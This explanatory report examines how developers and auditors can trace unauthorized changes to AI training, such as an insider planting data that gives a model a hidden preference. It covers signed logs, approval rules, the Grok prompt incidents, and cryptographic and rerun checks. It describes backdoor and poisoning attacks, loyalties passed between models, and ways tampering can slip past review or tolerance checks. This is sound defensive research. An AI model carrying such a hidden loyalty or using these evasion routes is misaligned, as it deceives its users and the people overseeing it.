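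A signer creates a digital signature by combining a hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. The signature identifies the key, but the auditor still has to find out who used it. Google's signatures link a model to a service account, which belongs to a program, not a person, so an auditor would need other logs to learn who started the program.

Signatures also have to come early, because an insider who alters a file before anyone signs it ends up with a valid signature on the altered file. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore consider provenance useful for security only if a protected system writes the record when it creates the file.

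An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones. A common design links each entry to the one before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the link stored with entry i. Changing any entry changes its link and every link after it.

### From a released model to one edit

Here is a short log for the version of the Norvane case in which the engineer added 400 answers disguised as customer-service data. The hashes are invented and cut to four characters.

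| Entry | What happened | File hash | Author | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support answers, version 6 | 5e18 | Product team | Dataset owner |
| 2 | Support answers, version 7, adds 400 "customer-service" answers | a93d | Engineer | Dataset owner |
| 3 | Data mix 12 includes a93d | c05a | Data team | Data mix owner |
| 4 | Run 88 loads c05a and produces the weights | b7e2 | Training program | Run lead |
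| 5 | Release of b7e2 to customers | b7e2 | Release team | Head of product |

The auditor works backwards from the weights on the servers. Their hash, b7e2, matches entry 5, so nobody has swapped the file since its release. Entry 4 shows that run 88 produced these weights using data mix c05a. Entry 3 shows that c05a includes the support answers with hash a93d, and entry 2 lists the engineer as the author of that version. Comparing it with version 6 reveals the 400 answers. The dataset owner approved them, but based on a false description.

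If the engineer hears about the audit and rewrites entry 2 to read "corrections about Norvane, as discussed", the links h₂ to h₅ no longer match their entries. An engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate all four in well under a second, and the links will match again. But if somebody outside the company received h₅ on release day, the new value won't match that copy. The security of the log depends on who else holds a copy of its latest link, and how recent that copy is. With weekly copies, an insider has up to a week to rewrite an entry without being detected. Sending a copy every hour uses very little bandwidth, because a link is only 32 bytes long.

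Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open how much detail to record about a dataset. The developer could record anything from only its address to a structure that encodes every example and shows whether a particular one was present. The usual structure is a tree, built by hashing each example, then hashing pairs of hashes until one remains. For a dataset of 500,000 examples, checking that one was included takes 19 other hashes. An outside auditor could confirm that a suspect example was in the data without seeing any others, which may matter to a developer worried about secrecy.

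These records establish which files the developer listed for run 88. Separate checks on the computation are needed to determine whether the run used exactly those files.

### Grok's two prompt changes

xAI's prompt incidents of 2025 are the best public examples of a company explaining an unapproved change to a model's behavior. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and in May somebody made it talk about "white genocide" in South Africa. The table compares what xAI disclosed at the time.

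| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Users could read the line | Described only as directing "a specific response on a political topic" |
| Author | An unnamed former OpenAI employee | Not disclosed |
| Purpose | The employee thought it would help | Not disclosed |
| Approver | Nobody | Nobody through the normal review, which somebody circumvented |

Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI reversed the February change once users pointed it out. Cofounder Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the employee hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet." He also argued that the system was working properly, since users could read the prompts. That openness did expose the change, but one employee had been able to alter what Grok told the public without a second person's agreement, so the approval system,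 if there was one, had failed.

By May xAI had a code review process for prompt changes. VentureBeat notes that the company didn't name anyone or give technical details of how the edit got past review. The person could have edited the live prompt directly, used an administrator's account or persuaded a reviewer to approve it, and an investigator would look at different people in each case. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

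According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, someone also deleted many of Grok's answers, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting its statement. Users had already shared screenshots, which served as an informal outside copy of the record. Grok's output also attributed the change to a "rogue employee" and, in a reply to one researcher, included the purported text of the change. Models often make up such details, so these outputs are poor evidence, even though xAI's later statement matched part of them.

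xAI promised additional checks, a monitoring team working around the clock and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps every version of a file. Outsiders can now see when xAI changes the published prompt. They still can't see the company's internal approvals or confirm that the published text is what Grok actually receives.

Even with so little disclosure, these changes were much easier to explain than a change in training would have been. Two computer scientists cited by Platformer suspected the system prompt because someone who wanted to change a chatbot's output very quickly, without regard for what else changed, would edit it. An investigator inside xAI could look for whoever edited one short file in the hours before the answers changed, then undo the edit and see whether the answers returned to normal.

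The 400 Norvane answers, by contrast, might sit in a dataset for three months before a training run loads them along with hundreds of other edits. Customers might notice the effect two months after that. By then the engineer may have left, and the developer may have deleted the access logs to save space. Undoing the edit means training the model again.

### Ways around the records

Three safeguards are standard in accounting and computer security. Separation of duties means the person who writes a change can't also approve it, deploy it or administer the log. Two-person approval means no change takes effect until a second person accepts it. Independent log custody means someone outside the training organization holds a copy of the log, or at least of its latest link. These safeguards work much better against some of the main ways of defeating a record than against others.

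| Failure | Separation of duties | Two-person approval | Independent log custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| False purpose | Keeps the author from weakening the filters too | Works only if the approver checks the content | Preserves the false description |
| Executive approves own change | Works if the approver doesn't report to the executive | Fails if the executive picks the approver | Preserves the record of the override |
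| Missing or rewritten log | Keeps the log's administrators out of training | Little help | Exposes rewriting, but not events that nobody logged |
| Data from a compromised model | Little help | Little help if the data look normal | Preserves the link to the model that wrote them |

Google built a system called Binary Authorization for Borg to stop any one person from putting unapproved code into production. A similar rule for prompts would have blocked the February change to Grok, but it would not have stopped the engineer who got the 400 answers approved by falsely describing them as customer-service data.

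If 20 of the 400 answers push Norvane, an approver who reads a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. But a single answer recommending a heat pump isn't alarming, and some poisoned data, such as the Phantom Transfer datasets, contain nothing obvious. Still, to get approval, the engineer has to put a lie in writing, and that record is useful later even if the lie fooled everyone at the time.

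It also matters who chooses the approver. If one engineer in 1,000 would knowingly help with a fraud, a randomly assigned approver will approve it about one time in 1,000, but the author of a change who can choose the approver only has to find one willing friend.

An insider might sabotage the filter that screens the data rather than tamper with the data directly. Banerjee and Aarne suggest occasionally planting known bad examples to check whether the filter still catches them.

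**Executives.** A chief executive who wants a change can often find someone to approve it. Banerjee and Aarne compare the risk with the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron, where power was concentrated and accountability weak. Someone who reports to the board and can't be dismissed by the executive would be a more credible approver than another manager. The developer could still allow emergency overrides, as long as the system notifies the outside custodian immediately and without needing anyone's consent.

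The rules on who may approve a change have to exist before anyone makes the change. If they let the chief executive alter any dataset without anyone else's approval, even flawless records would only show that a secret preference for Norvane was authorized.

**Missing and rewritten logs.** An outside copy of the latest link can reveal that someone rewrote an entry, but not that someone made a change without logging it. Training software is especially prone to unlogged changes. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that, because training is so expensive, many libraries let engineers feed new data or code into a run already under way.

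A company can record what a training run uses in three ways. The data-loading software can log each file, but it misses files that arrive by another route. The storage system can log every file access, though matching millions of accesses to particular models is difficult. The most thorough option is to run the training job in a sandbox that blocks any input missing from a declared list, but this works only if the company makes every team use it. Until then, an auditor can compare the first two logs. If the storage log shows that a run read a file missing from the data-loading log, that file would need an explanation.

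**Data written by other models.** Developers increasingly train on synthetic data written by existing models. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if one of those models has a secret loyalty, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. They recommend recording which model generated each example and treating data from the model's own family with extra suspicion, since subliminal learning works best between models with the same base. Because the text itself can look ordinary, an auditor needs this record to trace a suspect example to the records of the model that wrote it, and then to the model before that.

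Coding agents create a similar problem for approvals. When one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, the log lists two parties, but both may share the same hidden flaw. Requiring a human approver, or at least a model from another developer, would be safer.

### What the safeguards cost

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes", and that this keeps companies from adopting them. For example, a team that makes 50 changes a day and spends 20 minutes reviewing each one would spend about 17 hours a day on reviews, the work of two engineers. Waiting for approval probably slows the team more than the reviewing itself, since a researcher who wants to try an idea tonight may have to wait until someone approves it tomorrow.

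One protection is to split the data filters among teams to keep insiders from understanding the whole pipeline. This may produce worse filters, and it gives unusual power to the few people who do understand all of it.

Storage limits what a developer can keep. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it after each of 10,000 training steps would take 20 petabytes. Hashes of all those versions would fit in a third of a megabyte, but a hash is only useful for checking a file that somebody still has. Signing checkpoints also takes time, and in 2024 Google's signing software for openly shared models left checkpoint signing off by default.

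Google's experience with code suggests the burden of keeping these records is manageable if tools automate most of it. Its build system signs its output automatically, and the company introduced the requirements over several years. A developer could also let researchers experiment fairly freely and require full records only for whatever enters a production run. A dataset from an informal experiment would then need a recorded author, purpose and approver before the production run could load it.

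### What auditors can get now

The guidance from Google, the Coalition for Secure AI, and Banerjee and Aarne is voluntary, so no auditor can use it to demand a log. In their report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that NIST write security frameworks for AI developers, which would also be voluntary.

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was getting "employee-like access". According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without permission, although Anthropic may ask it to remove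 customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. This access might well include change and approval records, but METR's task is to assess risks, incidents and practices in general.

OpenAI's terms refer to training records more directly. The company announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will receive selected checkpoints, relevant training data and "training intervention records". If those records list each change to a run, with its author and approver, Apollo could partly determine whether changes to the runs it examines were authorized. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo will get relevant code and the rewards from reinforcement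 learning runs. An auditor could use these to look for something like the engineer's bonus.

However, the limits would hamper an investigation of an insider. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and claims it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavorable. An auditor looking for intent would most want to read the company's internal Slack messages, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read them.

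Access to staff is also restricted. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Because of this rule, a colleague who had seen the engineer alter the reward code might keep quiet. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the deal. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

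Apollo is looking for models, rather than employees, that work against the developer. Its evidence could still expose an insider, but only by chance, because nobody has asked Apollo to check who approved each input.

These arrangements are voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* emphasizes, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. The article also raises a conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group. A company with such ties would be a poor choice to hold the logs.

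State law covers training records only marginally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification, including by insiders. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help the colleague who saw the reward code. But it gives outside auditors no right to inspect change records. Another California law requires developers to post a summary of their training data, but that summary would be far too general to reveal 400 added answers. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting regulators request documentation on where training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Only regulators have that power, though, and the Act's list of required documents focuses on the data and the training process, not on which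 employee approved each change.

Lawsuits and government investigations can reveal more about individual changes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a "loss of control", and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into several AI companies. Neither concerns secret changes to training data, but in such cases a court or agency can compel a company to hand over messages, access logs and approval records. It can't recover records that the company never made or has already deleted. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which could be months after an engineer made the change.

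## Checking that the declared run produced the weights

The log for run 88 lists data mix c05a as the input and weights b7e2 as the output, but nothing in it proves that one produced the other. Suppose the engineer maintains the training program and changes it so that, after logging c05a, it also loads a file containing the 400 Norvane answers. Every hash would still match and every approval would be genuine, but they would describe a different run from the one that produced b7e2. An auditor could read the whole declared data mix and find nothing about Norvane.

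*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger. After each step, the developer records which documents the model trained on, its test scores and a hash of the new weights, and links the entries in a hash chain. An auditor recomputes the hashes, compares the first and last weights with the declared ones, and checks that the scores are consistent with the entries. The auditor doesn't repeat any of the training, so a program that trained on one batch and logged another would pass the audit.

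### The training transcript

To check the computation itself, an auditor needs a training transcript, which consists of the recipe, the data sequence and the intermediate checkpoints that the developer declares for a run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes it as

T = {M, D, W}

where M holds the settings and random seeds, D is the ordered sequence of training batches, and W is the series of checkpoints. Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, and the checkpoints have to include these or nobody can resume the run from them.

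The brute-force check is to start from the declared weights, repeat every training step with the same batches and seeds, and compare the resulting weights with the released model's. This differs from control runs, which use new seeds to measure how much behavior varies.

Shavit, who was designing a way for governments to verify each other's large training runs, gives four reasons why a full rerun won't work. The developer may refuse to reveal its data and weights. A rerun takes as much compute as the original. Small differences in hardware arithmetic make two honest runs diverge. A dishonest developer may also be able to invent a different transcript that ends at the same weights.

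Some of these objections are weaker when a developer investigates its own staff, because the company already has the data and post-training costs much less than pretraining. The arithmetic problem is the same for a developer as for an outside investigator.

### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000 each time it adds a 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

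Chips keep more digits than this, but they also add up enormous numbers of terms, and different chips split the work in different ways. A newer software library can also change the order of the additions. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so small differences carry forward and can grow. An auditor who reruns a long stretch of training may therefore get noticeably different weights even if everyone was honest.

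The usual response is to rerun short stretches and accept small differences.

### Proof-of-learning

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. As Shavit describes it, the auditor first checks that the starting weights look random, then picks several pairs of checkpoints that are k steps apart. For each pair, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared batches and compares the result, W′, with the declared later checkpoint, W:

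‖W − W′‖₂ < ε

The left side is the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding weights. The tolerance ε depends on hardware noise and the number of steps. A later version divides the distance by how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved 10 units and the rerun ends 0.1 units away, the error is about 1%.

Rerunning only a few segments saves computing, but the auditor might miss the segment that was tampered with. Suppose a run has 18 segments and the engineer added undeclared data in only one. An auditor who reruns two segments at random has an 11% chance of including it. If the engineer had added data throughout the run, rerunning any segment would reveal it, provided that the change exceeded ε.

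Jia's team assumed that a forger would want to spend less than the original training cost. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, later research showed that an adversary could spend less than honest training costs and still construct logs that pass the original scheme's check. An insider is also better placed to forge logs than the thief in an ownership dispute, because the insider knows the true transcript and may have plenty of computing power.

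### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter standard. An auditor should be able to tell which data produced the weights even if the developer is willing to spend more on a forgery than on the training. The checkpoints must come from the declared data, and it must be impractical to find another dataset that would produce the same checkpoints through honest training.

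A forger has much more freedom if they can choose the data or the starting weights after seeing where the run should end. Choi and colleagues remove this freedom by calculating the random seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment. The seed s fixes the order of the data and, in pretraining, the random starting weights. Changing one character in one example gives a different seed and so an unrelated order. Shavit suggests a similar commitment, in which the developer logs a hash of the data and settings before training.

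Post-training starts from an existing model, so the auditor can't insist on random starting weights and has to check instead that the run started from an agreed file. This check would not reveal a loyalty that somebody planted in that file during an earlier run.

The auditor also needs a cheap way to look for invented checkpoints, since rerunning every segment would cost as much as training. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. Let L(d, W) be the error of a model with weights W on example d. The memorization score is

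m(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − L(d, W)

If the transcript is honest, the score for a batch of data should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it.

This happened in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which Choi and colleagues trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, the score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment. They saw the same pattern in three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones. The pattern was weaker near the end of training, when the weights change more slowly. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any segments the auditor decides to rerun.

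The auditor can use the same scores to check whether the developer skipped data it claims to have used. The auditor sets a threshold at the change in score that 10% of unseen examples fall below. Suppose 1% of the declared training examples fall below this threshold in an honest run. If the developer skipped half the data, that half would behave like unseen text, and the share below the threshold would rise to about 5.5%. Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the fraction skipped. In the GPT-2 tests, this estimate consistently separated honest segments from those missing even 5% of the data.

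Tampering is more likely to involve extra data, which memorization tests can't find because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. Rerunning the segment can reveal the extra data. Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more from the code site GitHub, and the rerun exposed the addition in both cases. The weights had also moved unusually far in that segment, which would help an auditor decide where to look.

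But the 400 Norvane answers make up only 0.08% of a dataset of 500,000, about a sixtieth of the smallest addition in that test. Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't handle small additions and can't yet detect backdoors. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) at the French research institute CEA LIST tested a method called Proof-of-Training-Steps against backdoors. An auditor, who might be the trainer's supervisor, checks individual updates during training instead of waiting for the run to finish.

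Let Wₜ be the weights before an update, d the declared batch, L the training error and η the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. In its simplest form, the trainer computes

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇L(Wₜ; d)

The symbol ∇L stands for the gradient. The auditor starts from the same Wₜ and the same batch, but freezes the early layers and updates only the last ones. If the superscript r marks the layers the auditor updates, the auditor accepts the step when

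‖Wʳ(auditor) − Wʳ(trainer)‖₂ < ε

To set ε, the auditor makes repeated honest runs, measures the distances between them, and uses a high quantile of those distances as the limit.

Freezing the early layers saves time because the auditor doesn't have to calculate their gradients. It doesn't affect the answer for a single step, since the trainer also calculates every gradient before updating any weights. After several steps it does, because the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's haven't. When Seddik and colleagues checked up to four steps at once on a Llama model, detection got worse.

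The experiments used four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and two backdoors, one that made a model refuse ordinary requests and another that made it comply with harmful ones. Poisoned examples made up 10% to 100% of a batch. When they made up 10%, the first backdoor worked on 15.7% to 56.4% of prompts that contained the trigger, depending on the model.

Checking only the final layer, which produces the token scores, revealed poisoning of 10% of the batch in three of the four models. For the Llama model, the distance rose clearly only when half the batch was poisoned, although checking a few more layers helped. The check was sometimes three times as fast as the training step. It was also sensitive to secret extra steps, three of which raised the distance to more than three times that of a single poisoned step.

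These results are promising for detecting a crude attack. But Seddik and colleagues report how much the distances grew, not how often a fixed ε would catch an attack or reject an honest step. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer, and the method is poorly suited to LoRA, which usually doesn't update the final layer.

The study's poisoning rates were also high. If each batch held 128 examples and somebody scattered the 400 Norvane answers among the 500,000, only about one batch in ten would contain any, and usually just one, which is less than 1% of the batch. A single example might still change the weights by more than the hardware noise does, but the study doesn't test this.

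### What can hide inside the tolerance

Any tolerance that allows for hardware differences also allows some tampering. Suppose honest reruns of a step differ by up to 0.001, so the auditor sets the tolerance ε to 0.001. An insider who pushes the weights by 0.0009 in a chosen direction passes. Each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so the insider can repeat the push at every step and still pass. After 1,000 steps, the pushes add up to 0.9. If the hardware differences point in random directions, they mostly cancel out and add up to about 0.03.

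A smaller ε would give the insider less room to tamper but would also reject honest work. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) try to improve the comparison instead. Their method is designed for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The auditor reruns an interval, then calculates the gradients at the rerun and declared endpoints using the same batch. If the endpoints are nearly the same, the gradients should be too.

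Su and colleagues prefer to compare gradients because some training settings can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They sort the differences between the two gradients by size and compare the percentiles with limits from honest runs, because a single distance could hide a large change to a few weights. In the attack tests, the auditor rejected an interval if any percentile was more than three times its limit.

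They set the limits with ten different graphics chips, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Even without the factor of three, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed. Limits from one setup usually worked for another. The highest failure rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits from a mathematics dataset to general instructions.

The most demanding test used an attacker who knew the limits, stayed inside them, and tried to change selected predictions without affecting overall performance. This attacker beat proof-of-learning, the memorization method and a third older scheme in at least one setting each, but never succeeded against the new one. The largest model in these experiments was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion weights. The procedure required 14.3% more computation, not counting the one-time work of setting the limits. Su and colleagues claim to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients,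 and they don't cover attacks on the optimizer state.

### Making reruns match exactly

If reruns matched to the last digit, the auditor could set ε to zero, and a single altered word in a batch would normally cause a mismatch. Deterministic training is meant to produce exact matches by fixing the order of additions in every sum. However, the developer has to give up some of the fastest routines, and it's hard to get identical results from different types of chip.

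Recorded rounding relaxes the second requirement. The trainer calculates each result with extra digits, rounds it, and logs which way it rounded when the result was close to the midpoint between two values. The auditor's chip may produce a result just on the other side of the midpoint, but the auditor follows the log and gets the same rounded number. The log gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom, so the auditor should follow it only when the result is close to a midpoint.

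Both approaches require more computing. Su and colleagues report that deterministic replay adds 4.75 times as much computing as their method, which would put replay's overhead at about 68%. A developer might accept that much overhead for a final post-training run, but probably not for everyday experiments.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the developer's own machines check the run during training. The software writes a signed record of every update, with fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimizer state before and after. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to alter the weights in between. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates and compares the results.

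Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller product. Someone could in theory change the weights without changing this product, but only by altering many weights at once, which is easier for the random checks to catch.

Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. They detected undeclared data almost every time at the rates earlier research had found sufficient for effective poisoning. They also detected missing data.

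They spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, though, and this makes a big difference. If the software checks 1% of updates and k updates are dishonest, the chance of checking at least one is

1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is 98% if an insider spreads the 400 Norvane answers over 400 updates, but only about 4% if the insider packs them into four. Checking half of all updates would raise that 4% to 94%, but would take far more work. Four updates might not change the model's recommendations much, so the insider would face a trade-off between effect and secrecy.

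The method also depends on a small program that signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge, copy or modify it. This is a big assumption to make about an insider with full control of the training machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can, in principle, remove the need to trust the machine. A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify that the developer carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. The developer first commits to the data and weights by publishing something like a hash of them. It then turns the computation into a large system of equations and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation.

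*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first such proof for deep-learning training. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), that proof takes less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one update of a model with 70 billion weights could take almost two hours, and 10,000 updates more than two years. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that takes about 15 minutes per update for an image-recognition network.

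Fine-tuning with small add-ons is easier to prove because most of the model stays fixed, so *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls it the natural place to start. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a proof of this kind. A developer that uses a sample the declared policy doesn't allow, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof. This guarantee is much stronger than that of a random check. Liu and Sharma describe existing proofs of training as usually too slow to be practical, though they cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang arguing that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

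Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving the finished model's test score instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test prompts, so the developer can't adjust the weights to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed weights get on those prompts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

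An auditor could use this proof to measure how strongly a secret model favors the word "Norvane" without seeing its weights. The proof would not show how the model came to favor the word. The proof also applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, which might behave slightly differently from the one customers use.

### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An auditor who trusts the chip's maker can then confirm which training program ran. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof. Su and colleagues warn that the guarantee depends on the isolation holding, and cite recent research showing that AI workloads in these environments could still be attacked through the chip or its host computer.

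Even a perfect signature only identifies the program. If the approved program can read undeclared files, the engineer can still feed it the 400 answers. The signed record therefore has to cover every input as well as the code, and somebody has to read the code to check that no input is missing from the record.

Shavit proposes using the chips to detect runs that a developer left out of its records. From time to time, each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory, and the developer would later have to produce a transcript that explains the hash. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of this kind of logging as medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. It also discusses rerunning parts of training in a data center that both sides trust, which could verify practically everything about a run without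 exposing the developer's secrets.

Shavit's design is meant for large training runs that occupy many chips for weeks. A brief fine-tuning job that adds a preference for Norvane could finish between two snapshots.

The table compares the newer methods.

| Method | What the auditor checks | Largest model | Reported cost | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Memorization of 1% of the data, plus reruns of suspicious segments | 1 billion weights, but 124 million in the attack tests | 1.3% of training, plus reruns | Invented checkpoints; added or missing data |
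| Proof-of-Training-Steps | Single updates of the last layers | 1.5 billion | As little as a third of the time for a training step | Two backdoors; hidden steps |
| Gradient comparison | Random intervals of up to 2,000 steps | 4 billion | 14.3% more computing, plus setting the limits | Skipped work; altered data; targeted changes to predictions |
| Signed record of every update | 1% of updates, at random | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time | Added, swapped or missing data; altered weights |
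| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | The finished model's result on chosen prompts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations | Doesn't check the training |

Leading commercial models are probably far larger than any of these. The overheads may differ at that size, especially when a run uses thousands of chips at once.

### Declared poison passes

All the methods that check training compare what happened with what the developer declared. A toy model with a single weight shows what this comparison leaves out. Suppose each update moves the weight one tenth of the way towards the batch average. If the weight starts at 1 and the declared batch is 2, 4 and 6, the average is 4 and the new weight should be 1.3.

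| What the insider does | Weight the developer reports | Weight the auditor calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.3 | Pass |
| Secretly trains on 2, 4 and 12 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Fail |
| Adds a second, undeclared update on 2, 4 and 12 | 1.77 | 1.3 | Fail |
| Puts the 12 in the dataset before anyone declares it | 1.5 | 1.5 | Pass |

In the last row, the auditor reproduces the poisoned update exactly. A better protocol wouldn't catch it, because the arithmetic is correct and the declaration is true. As with control runs, the 400 Norvane answers or the 0.05 bonus would pass if they were part of the declared recipe, even with an ε of zero.

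The auditor therefore also needs the approval records and a review of the data. Both are more useful once the declared run has passed the check on the computation, because otherwise the auditor may be studying the wrong data. After a pass, the auditor has good reason to believe that the 400 answers in the file went into the model, and can ask who put them there and what they told the approver.

A failed check identifies a stretch of training in which something undeclared happened, though the cause may be an honest mistake rather than tampering. If the updates fail only between steps 4,000 and 4,010, the auditor can look at who had access to the machines at that time and which files they opened.

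### Reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning on example answers, the developer knows all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it then learns from, so nobody can commit to them in advance. Shavit says it isn't obvious how to extend his commitments to this case, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it. Seddik and colleagues haven't tested their protocol on reinforcement learning.

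Generating the answers again is unreliable because, even with the same random seed, a tiny rounding difference can occasionally change which token the model picks. If this happened once in 1,000 tokens, about 63% of 1,000-token answers would change somewhere. Everything after the first changed token could be different, so the rerun would soon be training on different text.

The developer can save the answers and their rewards, and declare them as data. The auditor can then replay the update to check that it follows from the saved answers and rewards. The auditor can also run the declared reward code on the saved answers to check the rewards, though this check is less exact if a grader doesn't always give the same score. Rerunning the code would catch a bonus that somebody added on the training machine, but not one in the declared code.

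The hardest thing to check is whether the saved answers are a fair sample of what the model wrote. An insider could generate extra answers, discard some that recommend Norvane's rivals, and save the rest. The model wrote every saved answer, so each one would look normal, and only the proportions would be wrong. If the model normally recommends Norvane 22% of the time, the standard error for 1,000 answers is about 1.3 percentage points. A saved batch with 32% would stand out, but one with 24% wouldn't. To detect a shift that small, the auditor would have to pool many batches, but the model's normal rate changes during training.

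Fixing the random seeds in advance would limit this kind of selection, because the auditor could regenerate a sample of answers and check that most of them match, or all of them if the arithmetic is exact. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually serve the same purpose. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes recent systems that prove an entire generated answer came from a committed model, but a developer would need a proof for each answer, and a single reinforcement learning run can generate millions.
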